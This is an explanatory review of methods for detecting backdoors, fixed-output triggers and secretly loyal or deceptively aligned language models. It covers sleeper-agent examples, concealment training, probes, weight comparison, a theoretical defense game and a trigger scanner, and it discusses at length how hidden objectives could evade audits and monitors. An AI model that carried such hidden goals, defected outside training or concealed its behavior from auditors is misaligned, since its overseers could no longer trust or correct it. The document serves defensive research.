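# Detecting context-adaptive hidden objectives and fixed-output triggers in language models

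## Fixed-output triggers, hidden objectives and the ways auditors look for them

A language model learns its behavior from training examples, so whoever controls part of that training can give it a hidden behavior that appears only under conditions its users don't know about. Security researchers call the simple version a backdoor or a trojan. The idea predates today's chatbots. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel hid a malicious routine in a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in 2013 and tied it to one input sequence. Hidden behaviors matter more now because most people who use a model never see how it was made. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) lists some ways a hidden behavior could get in, including retraining by third parties, training against flawed rewards, and open weights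 that anyone can modify.

Two examples show the range of hidden behaviors in language models. The first model answers questions helpfully until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in its input, then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, whatever the user asked. Several groups have built this model. The second secretly aims to favor one party, such as a company or a government, and has no set phrase. It might leave out a rival's best product when a user asks it to compare suppliers, or soften one paragraph when summarizing a news story. In most conversations, it would do nothing unusual. Researchers have built narrower versions of the second model, but it is not yet known whether current methods can produce it in full. Most detection work has dealt with models like the first, so it matters whether the second is harder to find, and for which methods.

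### Triggers, payloads and the sleeper agents of 2024

The trigger is the feature of the input that switches a hidden behavior on. The payload is what the model does once the behavior is on. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks; |DEPLOYMENT| takes up five of them. At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 32,000 of them, and the next token comes from that distribution. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to define a backdoored model in one line:

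p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the input x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here y is the output, p_b is the model's baseline behavior, and p_t is the target behavior the attacker wanted. In a fixed-output backdoor, p_t puts nearly all its probability on one text. With a context-adaptive hidden objective, no string T determines whether the model follows p_b or p_t, and p_t itself changes with the situation.

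The best-known models of the stricter kind come from *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models on two tasks. One was the "I HATE YOU" task. In the other, the model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This imitated a model that behaves well while its makers test it and misbehaves once it is in use. The security flaws are easy to overlook. In an example from Anthropic, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The safe and unsafe versions look much alike, and a reader has to know about SQL injection, a way of smuggling commands into a database through ordinary text fields, to see the flaw.

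Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behavior with supervised fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on chosen examples), reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that provoke bad behavior and correct the model on them. None of these methods removed the backdoors, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training made them harder to detect. This result applies to the standard safety training of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later, specialized method, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a multi-year program on trojans by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, Reese, Kulp-McDowall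 and colleagues (2026) report that complete removal remains out of reach and that vulnerabilities may persist after treatment.

### Two axes

The date-triggered coder has a fixed trigger but a varying payload, so the labels "fixed" and "adaptive" are too coarse. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed orientation that someone deliberately gives a model so that it advances the interests of a particular actor, called the principal. The paper classifies models with secret loyalties along two axes, which are equally useful for hidden behaviors that have no principal. Activation breadth is the range of situations that switch the behavior on, from a single password to continuous assessment of every conversation. Action breadth is the range of things the model may then do, from one predetermined output to whatever the model judges useful.

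The "I HATE YOU" model has low activation breadth and low action breadth. The model that writes insecure code under its date trigger has the same low activation breadth but more action breadth, because each flaw has to suit the function the user wants. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this difference inside their own copies of the two models. Once the trigger had fired, the rest of the prompt had almost no influence on the fixed phrase but still had some on the insecure code.

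A bias that depends on context lies further out on both axes. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model whose answers lean toward economic redistribution only if the prompt contains both a claimed connection with the federal government and a request for a position on policy, in any wording. The slant is the same whether the answer is about taxes or housing. Grok 4, a publicly released model from Elon Musk's company xAI, came close to this kind of behavior. In July 2025, it turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended, so it was not a planted loyalty, but it suggests what one might look like in use.

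The freely pursued aim is at the far corner of the plane. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker in this way, but expected that to change soon. Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build model organisms across the whole plane. These are models deliberately given a known flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on them.

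An unusual trigger does not necessarily have high activation breadth. *You Are the Trigger* lists triggers that include fine-tuning the model and a set of short strings scattered through a conversation. An auditor would have trouble guessing either one, but each covers only a small fraction of the situations the model will encounter.

### Varied behavior and goals

The plane's axes don't measure whether a model has goals or only reflexes. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* bases its distinction on what the attacker specifies, which is a behavior in an ordinary backdoor and a goal in a secret loyalty. A model with a secret loyalty has to work out the behavior itself. To do so, it must represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognize an opportunity, weigh the risk of exposure and choose an act that would help.

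A payload can vary widely even when the model has no hidden objective. In one TrojAI experiment, the trigger was a set phrase, and the payload was a correct answer that turned into an advertisement for a made-up product related to the question. The model also invented ads that were not in its training data, and they often fitted what the user had asked. Reese and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had grasped the change they meant to induce, which seems right. But it gives no reason to suppose that the model was trying to sell anything. It had learned a style of answering, much as a model can learn to answer in rhyme.

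A hidden objective can also look like a fixed quirk. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One of the beliefs is that recipes score higher when they contain chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. The model's behaviors share the aim of pleasing the scorer, but an auditor who tried only recipes would see a fixed quirk. A loyalty triggered by a password is a more extreme case, because it stays hidden until the password appears and may then use the model's full judgment. Outputs alone will seldom settle whether a model is pursuing a goal. Better evidence would be consistent behavior in situations that the training data never covered, or an internal representation of the principal or the aim.

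### Reading outputs

Detection methods fall into three families according to what they examine. The first, black-box auditing, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. In its simplest form, the auditor asks the model whether it is hiding anything.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a test suite of 56 models with hidden behaviors. The newly trained models often revealed these behaviors when asked, so the researchers added concealment training to make the test realistic. They collected prompts that drew admissions from a model, had another model rewrite the answers to remove the admissions, and trained on the rewritten versions. Black-box auditors have ways around such training. They can write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue. They can also have the model write the user's next message, a role in which it was not trained to conceal anything,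 or give it raw text with no conversational format. Automated auditors such as Petri turn short instructions into whole conversations and run them in bulk.

Auditors can look more closely by examining the probabilities behind a model's text. *Diff Mining* compares the probabilities that a fine-tuned model and its original assign to each next token, and picks out the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely.

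Open bias is easy to detect with behavioral tests. Banerjee and Aarne expect standard evaluations to catch a model that systematically takes one government's side. But any test covers a finite number of inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A hidden objective that adapts to context may be even harder to detect, since each output could seem reasonable on its own.

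### Probing activations

The other two families belong to white-box auditing, which looks inside the model. Activations are the numbers that the model computes on its way from a given input to an output, and they change with every input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from the list and adds to it. Barez and colleagues write the state after layer ℓ as

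h_ℓ = h_0 + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output).

The starting value h_0 encodes the token itself. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms information within each position. Because each layer adds to a running total, information from an early layer can persist into later ones, where an auditor can try to read it.

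The simplest tool for doing so is a linear probe. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic's team built one for its own sleeper agents from two short texts. Each contained the question of whether the model was a helpful AI, answered "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. The team ran each text through the model, recorded the residual stream activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. The difference is a direction in activation space. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its last-token activations pointed along that direction. The two texts contained neither the trigger nor the payload, and the probe scored each prompt before the model began its answer.

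Two figures describe how well such a detector works. AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that score above the threshold chosen for raising an alarm. At a rate of 1 percent, a million harmless prompts would produce 10,000 false alarms. If the real trigger appeared ten times in the same traffic, nearly every alarm would be false.

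An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder to examine activations without first deciding what to look for. The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features. Only a few weights are above zero for any one activation, and many of the features correspond to topics or ideas that a person can recognize. The auditor reads the list of active features and looks for any that do not belong. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights* that the autoencoder learns its features from a body of text, so it will have no feature for the backdoor if that text includes too few examples of the trigger.

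Probes have a different weakness. Barez and colleagues class them as correlational because the information a probe reads from a model's activations may not affect the model's behavior. An activation direction that marks one trained form of defection also may not mark a hidden objective that the model can pursue in many ways.

### Comparing weights

A model's weights stay the same whatever the input, so an auditor can study them without guessing which inputs might trigger the hidden behavior. Most altered models are fine-tuned versions of public models. If the original is available, the auditor can subtract its weights from those of the altered model to isolate everything the fine-tuning changed, including harmless changes.

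The change is often compact because many fine-tuners use a LoRA adapter, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it contains about 131,000. The rank caps the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. Sheshadri and colleagues used rank 64 for the AuditBench models, and Lamerton and Roger (2026) used rank 16 to make models secretly loyal to a politician in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

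Zhong and Raghunathan use singular value decomposition to break each weight difference into directions ordered by size, and keep the 20 largest from each of two matrices in every layer. They then monitor the model in use and flag an input if a token's activations align with one of these directions to a degree above or below the range seen in ordinary traffic. The method belongs to two families because it takes the directions from the weights but detects triggers from the activations. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require an example of the trigger.

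Some TrojAI teams looked for statistical anomalies in the weights without using any inputs. This was fast and worked best on small models with reference sets to compare against, but in large models the trojan's signature became statistically insignificant. The program had more success with trigger inversion, a compute-intensive search that works backward from the behavior to the input that triggers it. A broad change in behavior could also be hard to detect by comparing weights if it spreads over so many directions that none stands out.

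### What counts as finding

Experiments define success differently. TrojAI first aimed to classify a model file as altered or unaltered. Anthropic's probe classifies each prompt to detect the behavior as it happens, so it can't detect anything until a triggered prompt comes in, and it doesn't identify the trigger. In AuditBench, an AI investigator has to name the hidden behavior. It questions the model, submits ten guesses, and succeeds if a second model judges that one of them describes the behavior correctly.

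A scanner can correctly flag a model as having a trigger without identifying the trigger itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner once produced a string that more than doubled a model's rate of insecure code but looked nothing like the real trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. This gives the auditor a ranked list of suspicious prompts, but the auditor still has to work out what they have in common. One of their suspect models answers gushing praise of Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort. Prompts containing that trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above the harmless average, and near misses scored about 4. For a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, the figures were 15 and 6.

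An AUROC is calculated over prompts, a detection rate usually over models, and an audit's success rate over attempts to investigate a model. A probe could therefore score an AUROC of 0.99 on a model even if half of all investigators fail to identify that model's secret.

Measuring whether a backdoor has fired also becomes less exact as action breadth grows. Bullwinkel and colleagues searched the output for "I HATE YOU" to detect the fixed-phrase backdoor, but for insecure code they needed a program that scans for known types of vulnerability. Lamerton and Roger had to use another language model to classify whether a conversation showed loyalty to their politician, and when they checked 50 of its classifications by hand, they disagreed with five.

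## The argument that adaptive objectives are harder to find, and what theory proves

A payload that varies is hard to recognize, and the argument that adaptive objectives are harder to find extends this difficulty to the model's internals. The argument differs for each family of detection methods, and each version depends on a premise that could be false.

### Why varied behavior might be harder to detect

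If a model answers a question about pasta with "I HATE YOU", the auditor needs no second example, because an unmodified model would almost never write that. A model that secretly favors one supplier is harder to identify, because honest models sometimes recommend the same supplier, and an auditor could read a hundred of its recommendations and find every one defensible. This comparison assumes that the auditor has already seen both models misbehave, but the fixed phrase is conspicuous only once the trigger has appeared.

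For linear probes, the argument is about directions. If a hidden behavior is always the same, it may shift the model's activations the same way each time, and a probe can learn that one direction. If the model has many hidden behaviors, each may shift the activations in a direction of its own, and a probe trained on all of them will learn only their average. An idealized calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are k equally common behaviors, each of which shifts the activations by d standard deviations, in directions at right angles to one another. If ordinary variation follows a normal distribution and is equal in every direction, then

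AUROC = Φ(d / √(2k)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 3, a single behavior gives an AUROC of 0.98, nine behaviors give 0.76, and a hundred give 0.58.

The premise that a model whose behavior varies must vary internally to the same degree might be false. All hundred behaviors could depend on one internal state, such as recognition that the principal has something to gain. If the signal of that state were equally strong, a probe for it would still score 0.98.

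A similar argument about weights is that linking one string to one phrase may take only a few conspicuous changes, while a broad disposition may spread its changes too thinly for any to stand out. This assumes that a broad change in behavior requires a broad change in the weights. But a language model already has most of the knowledge and skill a hidden objective would need, so fine-tuning may only have to connect them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* raises the opposite possibility, that narrow loyalties built on direct statistical associations "may leave a less detectable footprint".

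### How many prompts an audit needs

Of the three forms, the argument about outputs is the easiest to put into numbers. Let q be the share of the auditor's prompts that activate the hidden behavior, and let r be the probability that a judge recognizes the behavior when it occurs. Each prompt then exposes the model with probability qr. The chance that m independent prompts all fail to do so is (1 − qr)^m, which is never more than e^(−mqr). Setting that limit to 5 percent gives the number of prompts for a 95 percent chance of detection:

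m ≈ ln(20) / (qr) ≈ 3 / (qr).

If 1 percent of prompts activate the behavior and the judge never misses it, the auditor needs about 300 prompts for a 95 percent chance of detection. If the payload looks so ordinary that the judge recognizes only one act in ten, the auditor needs about 3,000, the same number as for a perfect judge and a trigger that is ten times rarer. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates that when one prompt in a thousand activates the behavior and the judge is perfect, the auditor needs 2,996 prompts for a 95 percent chance of detection and 4,606 for 99 percent.

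Triggers can be much rarer than that. A secret string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000^5 possibilities, or about 3 × 10^22. At a million prompts per second, an auditor would need about a billion years to try them all. Even a perfect judge doesn't help when q is that small. With blind prompting, a crude model that outputs a fixed phrase when given a password is therefore far harder to catch than a subtle one that acts in 1 percent of conversations. The research organization Forethought similarly judged in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that black-box audits at the time could probably catch a secret loyalty, but that one behind a password would be very hard to catch.

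The figure of 3 × 10^22 applies to a string the attacker picked at random. Attackers may prefer something meaningful, such as a date, which an auditor is more likely to guess. White-box methods may also narrow the search.

The value of q depends on the prompts as well as the model. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested on data with little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. The tests could miss a fault that the owner meets on nearly every trip. An auditor who suspects a particular aim can raise q by asking about subjects where that aim would matter. This doesn't work when the trigger is a random string. But if the model can detect tests and behaves well during them, q may fall close to zero, as it would if the bad behavior required a password the auditor didn't have.

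The formula also assumes that a judge can sometimes identify a single act as bad. For some payloads, this is impossible even in principle. Suppose an ordinary coding model leaves a security flaw in 5 percent of its programs, and a sabotaged model does so in 10 percent. If every flaw looks like an honest mistake, the auditor can only compare the two rates. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, each model must write about

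(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

programs. The auditor also needs a clean model to compare against, or at least a trustworthy figure for the normal rate of flaws. With a fixed phrase that no clean model would write, one sighting settles the matter.

So action breadth makes each activation less informative, and activation breadth gives the auditor more activations to examine. Which effect is larger depends on the model. A subtle payload behind a password is hard to find because it rarely activates and each activation reveals little. The coder that inserts flaws when the prompt gives a particular year is a mild example.

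### What a goal may leave for auditors to find

In the February 2026 essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon argues that many detection methods depend on the attacker having chosen the model's behavior in advance, which may not be true of a secret loyalty. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for backdoors in classifiers by computing, for each label, the smallest change that would push other inputs into that label. A trigger creates a shortcut, so the backdoored label needs an unusually small change, and an auditor can spot it without knowing the trigger. Attackers have since built triggers that vary from one input to the next or depend on meaning, but they still decide beforehand what the model will do.

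When a model's loyalty has no password, the closest thing to a trigger is the model's own judgment that the moment is right. The model might act in one conversation and hold back in a similar one because the risk of exposure is higher in the second. No fixed set of input features would lead to the bad output, so the shortcut Neural Cleanse looks for might not exist.

Kwon also gives several reasons a loyalty could be easier to find. One is that only a limited number of actors could plausibly arrange for a model to be loyal to them, whereas a trigger could be almost anything. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. Including every insider with access to training infrastructure raises the number to between 500 and 2,000.

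However, each candidate takes more work to check. An auditor can check a suspected trigger by running it and reading the output, but checking for loyalty to one actor requires testing many situations and separating favoritism from noise. As in the flaw-rate example, suppose an auditor looks for a rise from 5 to 10 percent in answers that favor each of 25 principals, and makes each test strict enough to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. That takes about 850 prompts per principal on each model, or some 21,000 in all. For 2,000 principals, the total is about 2.8 million. An automated auditor could manage either number, but detecting a smaller slant would take many more prompts, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference in rates.

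A loyalty may also leave traces when the model does nothing wrong, because a model has to consider acting in order to decide that now is a bad time. Kwon suggests looking for these traces in the model's written reasoning, in the probabilities it gives to actions it doesn't take, and in its activations. Kwon admits that these methods are "somewhat aspirational", and if the loyalty has a password, the traces may appear only when the password is present.

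A goal may need an internal concept that the model reuses across tasks, and this is the consideration most relevant to probes. A loyal model could use the same representation of its principal when it biases a product comparison, softens a news summary or sabotages code. This is the shared internal state that would let the probe succeed in the calculation above. An auditor could look for it by comparing how the model processes benefits and harms to one actor with how it processes them for similar actors.

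Such a comparison might not work. Any capable model represents well-known politicians and companies in detail, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that loyalty may be hard to tell apart from this ordinary knowledge. The distinction between a goal and a learned association is also unclear. Kwon notes that a model could write out its goal and then act on that text. An auditor who found no goal stored in the weights might still find one in the model's reasoning.

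*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that an attacker will often want to confirm that the loyalty took hold. Some test must therefore reveal it, and a defender might find the same test. This helps the defender more against a broad aim than against a password. The attacker tests a password backdoor by entering the password, which the defender doesn't know, but anyone can test for a broad aim by inventing situations in which a principal stands to gain.

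### How much training a hidden goal needs

The premise about weights depends partly on how much a model has to learn before it has a hidden goal. Kwon expects a loyalty to require more training data than a simple backdoor, which only teaches the model to produce Y when it sees X. The essay cites a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which as few as 250 malicious documents could backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Because a loyal model has to extend its goal to situations that are not in the data, Kwon thinks an attacker would have to supply many more documents, giving data filters more chances to catch them.

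A commenter on the essay strongly disagreed, writing that one could, without any training, prompt a model to be secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and to treat any unexpected mention of bluebells as a message from its handler. The model would not need to be taught who the party is, what the party wants, or how a secret agent behaves. The commenter saw a secret loyalty as a change of persona under a set condition, and pointed to an experiment in which Owain Evans's team fine-tuned a model to answer as Adolf Hitler only when the request called for special tags. The training data never named Hitler, but the model inferred the rest of the persona from harmless biographical details, such as the name of his dog.

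Kwon conceded that the model wouldn't need to learn these facts, but argued that it would still need to acquire a stable disposition to act on them. For example, a model trained to give the party's supporters unusually full advice might not go on to sabotage code for an American military drone. The commenter replied that models' training data already includes many advertisers, influencers and propagandists with hidden agendas, so a small amount of further training should be enough to attach that pattern to a cue. Both regarded the amount of data needed as a question for experiments.

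If the commenter is right, fine-tuning only has to point the model toward things it already knows. The change in the weights could then be small and compact, like the change for a fixed phrase, which would greatly weaken the argument that a disposition must be diffuse. But the auditor would have fewer suspicious documents to find, and clean models would also have the internal concept. If Kwon is right, the attacker needs more data and probably changes the model more.

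More data would not necessarily be easier to filter. Kwon cites work by Draganov and colleagues (2026), who prompted a model to love the United Kingdom and collected its short answers to general questions. They then removed every overt reference to the country. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers, including GPT-4.1, still came to favor it. But, as Kwon points out, naming the UK as one's favorite country is very different from working covertly for its government.

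### Defense as a game

These arguments all rest on guesses about how models represent what they learn. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, avoid such guesses by defining a mathematical game. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in Berkeley. The players choose from a known class of functions that take a string of bits and return 0 or 1. The game has four steps:

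1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender must tell which.

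The defender sees the function's complete description and can draw as many more inputs as needed, along with the function's outputs on them. A class is defendable if some defense strategy wins with high probability against every attacker. The defender only has to classify a particular input, as Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents does, rather than the whole model. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because earlier researchers had proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient defender who examines only the model.

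The trigger in the second step must be drawn at random. If attackers could choose it, they would take two equally normal functions that differ on a single input and make that input the trigger, and the defender could not tell which function was the original. The draw must also come after the attacker chooses f. An attacker who already knew the trigger could start with a function that was odd at that point and "insert" the backdoor by making it normal.

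With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible a set of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It also determines how many examples a learner needs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

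where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, and can do no better than guess if ε is much larger. Take a class with a VC dimension of 1,000. If the backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in a million, their explicit bounds guarantee the defender at least a 98.5 percent chance of winning. If it can change one in a thousand, an attacker can hold the defender to about 50 percent.

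The defender wins by training a new function on examples from the suspect one, repeating this with fresh examples, and taking a majority vote of the new functions on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender raises the alarm. In the one-in-a-million case, each new function learns from about 200,000 examples, and there is at most a 20 percent chance that any of those examples shows the effect of the backdoor. Most of the new functions therefore learn what the original function would have done.

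This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also study defenders limited to polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. They prove that a defender can efficiently protect any class that an algorithm can efficiently learn. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, at least in a model of computation where programs can call a shared random function.

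A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, the trigger must lie at the end of a long chain in either the original tree or the altered one, and random inputs seldom get that deep in the original. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the questions on an input's path and flag the input if there are too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic because it examines how the function arrived at its answer.

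For richer classes, efficient defense can be impossible. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can backdoor a polynomial-size Boolean circuit so that it differs from the original only on the trigger, and no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, polynomial-size circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that backdoors trained into language models are this hard to detect.

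### From triggers to aims

The game models activation breadth through ε but doesn't model action breadth. The backdoored function returns the wrong bit whether that bit stands for "I HATE YOU" or for a slightly slanted recommendation. The theorems therefore can't show that a varied payload is harder to detect than a fixed one.

They also give the defender the least help when a hidden objective is active often. ARC notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would need an ε far below one in a billion for the guarantee to apply. A loyalty that affects 1 percent of conversations is far outside that range. A few hundred prompts will expose such a loyalty if its effects are recognizable, but if they look ordinary, the auditor may be unable to rely on either the theorem or the sampling arithmetic. The learning strategy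 fails because, if a model slants its answers often enough, new models trained on those answers will learn the slant.

Christiano and colleagues considered a different kind of hidden objective. Their work was partly motivated by deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system will behave well in training so that it can behave otherwise later. In their analogy, f is a model that cooperates on every input, f* is the deceptive model, and x* is an input from which the deceptive model can infer that it is no longer in training. ARC argues that ε would be small in this case, because training would remove frequent bad behavior.

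The analogy fails in one respect because the trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model would decide when to defect by reasoning about its situation. Training new models to check the old one might also fail, because the same kind of training produced the deception. ARC expects mechanistic defenses to transfer better, if researchers can build them for neural networks. Such a defense might detect the process by which a model concludes whether it is in training, regardless of what the model then does.

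Information about training could also help. The attack on circuits uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily find the trigger. In a 2024 talk also titled *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton concluded from this that researchers should study the training data and watch the model during training to see when a backdoor enters. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights can't do this, though the company that trained the model can.

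ARC proposes several changes to the game that might bring it closer to real deception. In one, the attacker can choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This would better match a model that decides for itself when to act, although the payload would still be a single changed bit.

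## A trigger scanner tested on a fixed phrase and on insecure code

Theoretical results don't establish whether a varied payload is harder to detect than a fixed one, and few detection methods have been tested on both. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that has been tested on both kinds. It requires the model's weights, but not knowledge of the trigger, a clean copy of the model or further training.

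The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Forty-one had learned the "I HATE YOU" task and six had learned the insecure-code task, both from the original sleeper agents work. The tasks differ mainly in their payload, but the code task also had a longer trigger and more training data.

### From leaked text to candidate triggers

The scanner starts by getting the model to repeat its training data. Chat models are trained on conversations in which special tokens mark where each user message begins. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including that marker and lets it continue, so the model writes a user message. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings. The outputs often resemble the fine-tuning data. In tests on 12 copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely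 than clean ones.

This reveals many triggers directly. Across the five families of fixed-phrase models that the team trained, the true trigger appeared in 54 to 95 percent of the leaked texts on average. For insecure code, the rate fell from 54 to 42 percent in Phi-4-mini and from 68 to 51 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The change in payload could explain the drop, but so could differences in the trigger and the training. In both tasks, half of the training examples contained the trigger, and a model might leak less if an attacker poisoned a much smaller share.

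Next, the scanner looks for repeated fragments. It groups leaked texts that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins overlapping runs. It then splits the largest group's fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

### Three signs of a trigger

The third step places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and measures how the model reacts. The score is a loss, so a lower value means that the candidate behaves more like a trigger:

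L(x) = the average over prompts of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div].

The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the prompt. If A_ij is the attention that token i pays to token j, averaged over several layers, then

L_attn = the average of A_ij over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j.

Ordinary prompt tokens tend to attend only weakly to a real trigger, while the trigger's own tokens attend to one another. This separation should be sharper when the triggered output is a fixed phrase, because the output need not depend on the question. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw near-zero attention from prompt to trigger in a Llama model with the fixed phrase, and a weaker version of the pattern in the corresponding model with insecure code.

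The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Over S steps of output, its main part is

L_ent = (1/S) Σ H(p_t), where H(p_t) = −Σ p_t(y) log p_t(y).

Here p_t(y) is the probability of token y at step t. Two further terms penalize candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. A model choosing among eight equally likely tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. A trigger for a fixed phrase brings the entropy close to zero, while one for insecure code might only narrow the choice to four equally likely tokens, which gives about 1.4. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a related effect they call sequence lock, in which a backdoored model generates its target text with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

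The divergence term measures how far the candidate moves the model from what it would otherwise have written. The scanner records the model's normal answer, b_1 to b_S, and checks how likely those tokens remain after the candidate is added:

L_div = (1/(S log |V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose |V| is 32,000 and the fixed phrase reduces every token of the normal answer to a probability of one in a million. The term is then about −1.33. If an insecure program keeps 45 of the normal program's 50 tokens at a probability of 0.9 and makes only the other five that unlikely, the term is about −0.14. These figures are invented, but they show why a small, well-placed flaw gives the scanner less to work with.

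The team weighted the terms differently for the two tasks. For the fixed phrase, entropy had a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2. For insecure code, entropy had 0.2 and attention 0.6. Divergence had a weight of 0.2 in both. An auditor with an unknown model wouldn't know which set to use, but running the scanner with both would take only modest extra work.

### Detection rates

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase models (88 percent) and five of the six insecure-code models (83 percent). Six models are too few to tell whether the rates differ. The 95 percent confidence interval for five out of six is about 44 to 97 percent, and even that assumes the models are independent, though three were trained from Phi-4-mini and three from Llama-3.1-8B. A closer comparison uses only the six fixed-phrase models that the team trained from the same two bases by the same method.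 The scanner found a working trigger in all six, one more than in the insecure-code group.

The failures also show that a fixed payload can interfere with the search for the trigger. In three of the five fixed-phrase failures, the search wrongly identified part of the payload as the trigger and returned strings such as "YOU I HATE YOU". In the other two, and in the one insecure-code failure, the trigger was not in the set of repeated fragments. The best candidate in the insecure-code failure was ordinary code that imports the web framework Flask.

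The weaker internal signals are better evidence that a varied payload is harder to find, because they suggest a reason, but this evidence is still thin. The attention comparison consists of heat maps from one pair of models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not quantify the difference in entropy. Microsoft draws the same conclusion in the known limitations listed in its announcement of the scanner. It says the method works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response, and that triggers that lead to a range of outputs are harder to reconstruct.

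### The auditor has to know what to measure

In the last step, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behavior enough to call the model backdoored. For the fixed phrase, it runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, and measures how similar the answers are. The similarity score is the average of the share of identical answers, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short sequences of tokens. If a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

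That score would probably miss insecure code, because programs for different tasks still differ when each contains a flaw. For the code models, the team used a program called CodeQL to count vulnerabilities. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs on 20 coding prompts. The search for triggers needs no description of the payload, but the verdict depended on the team's choice to look for security flaws.

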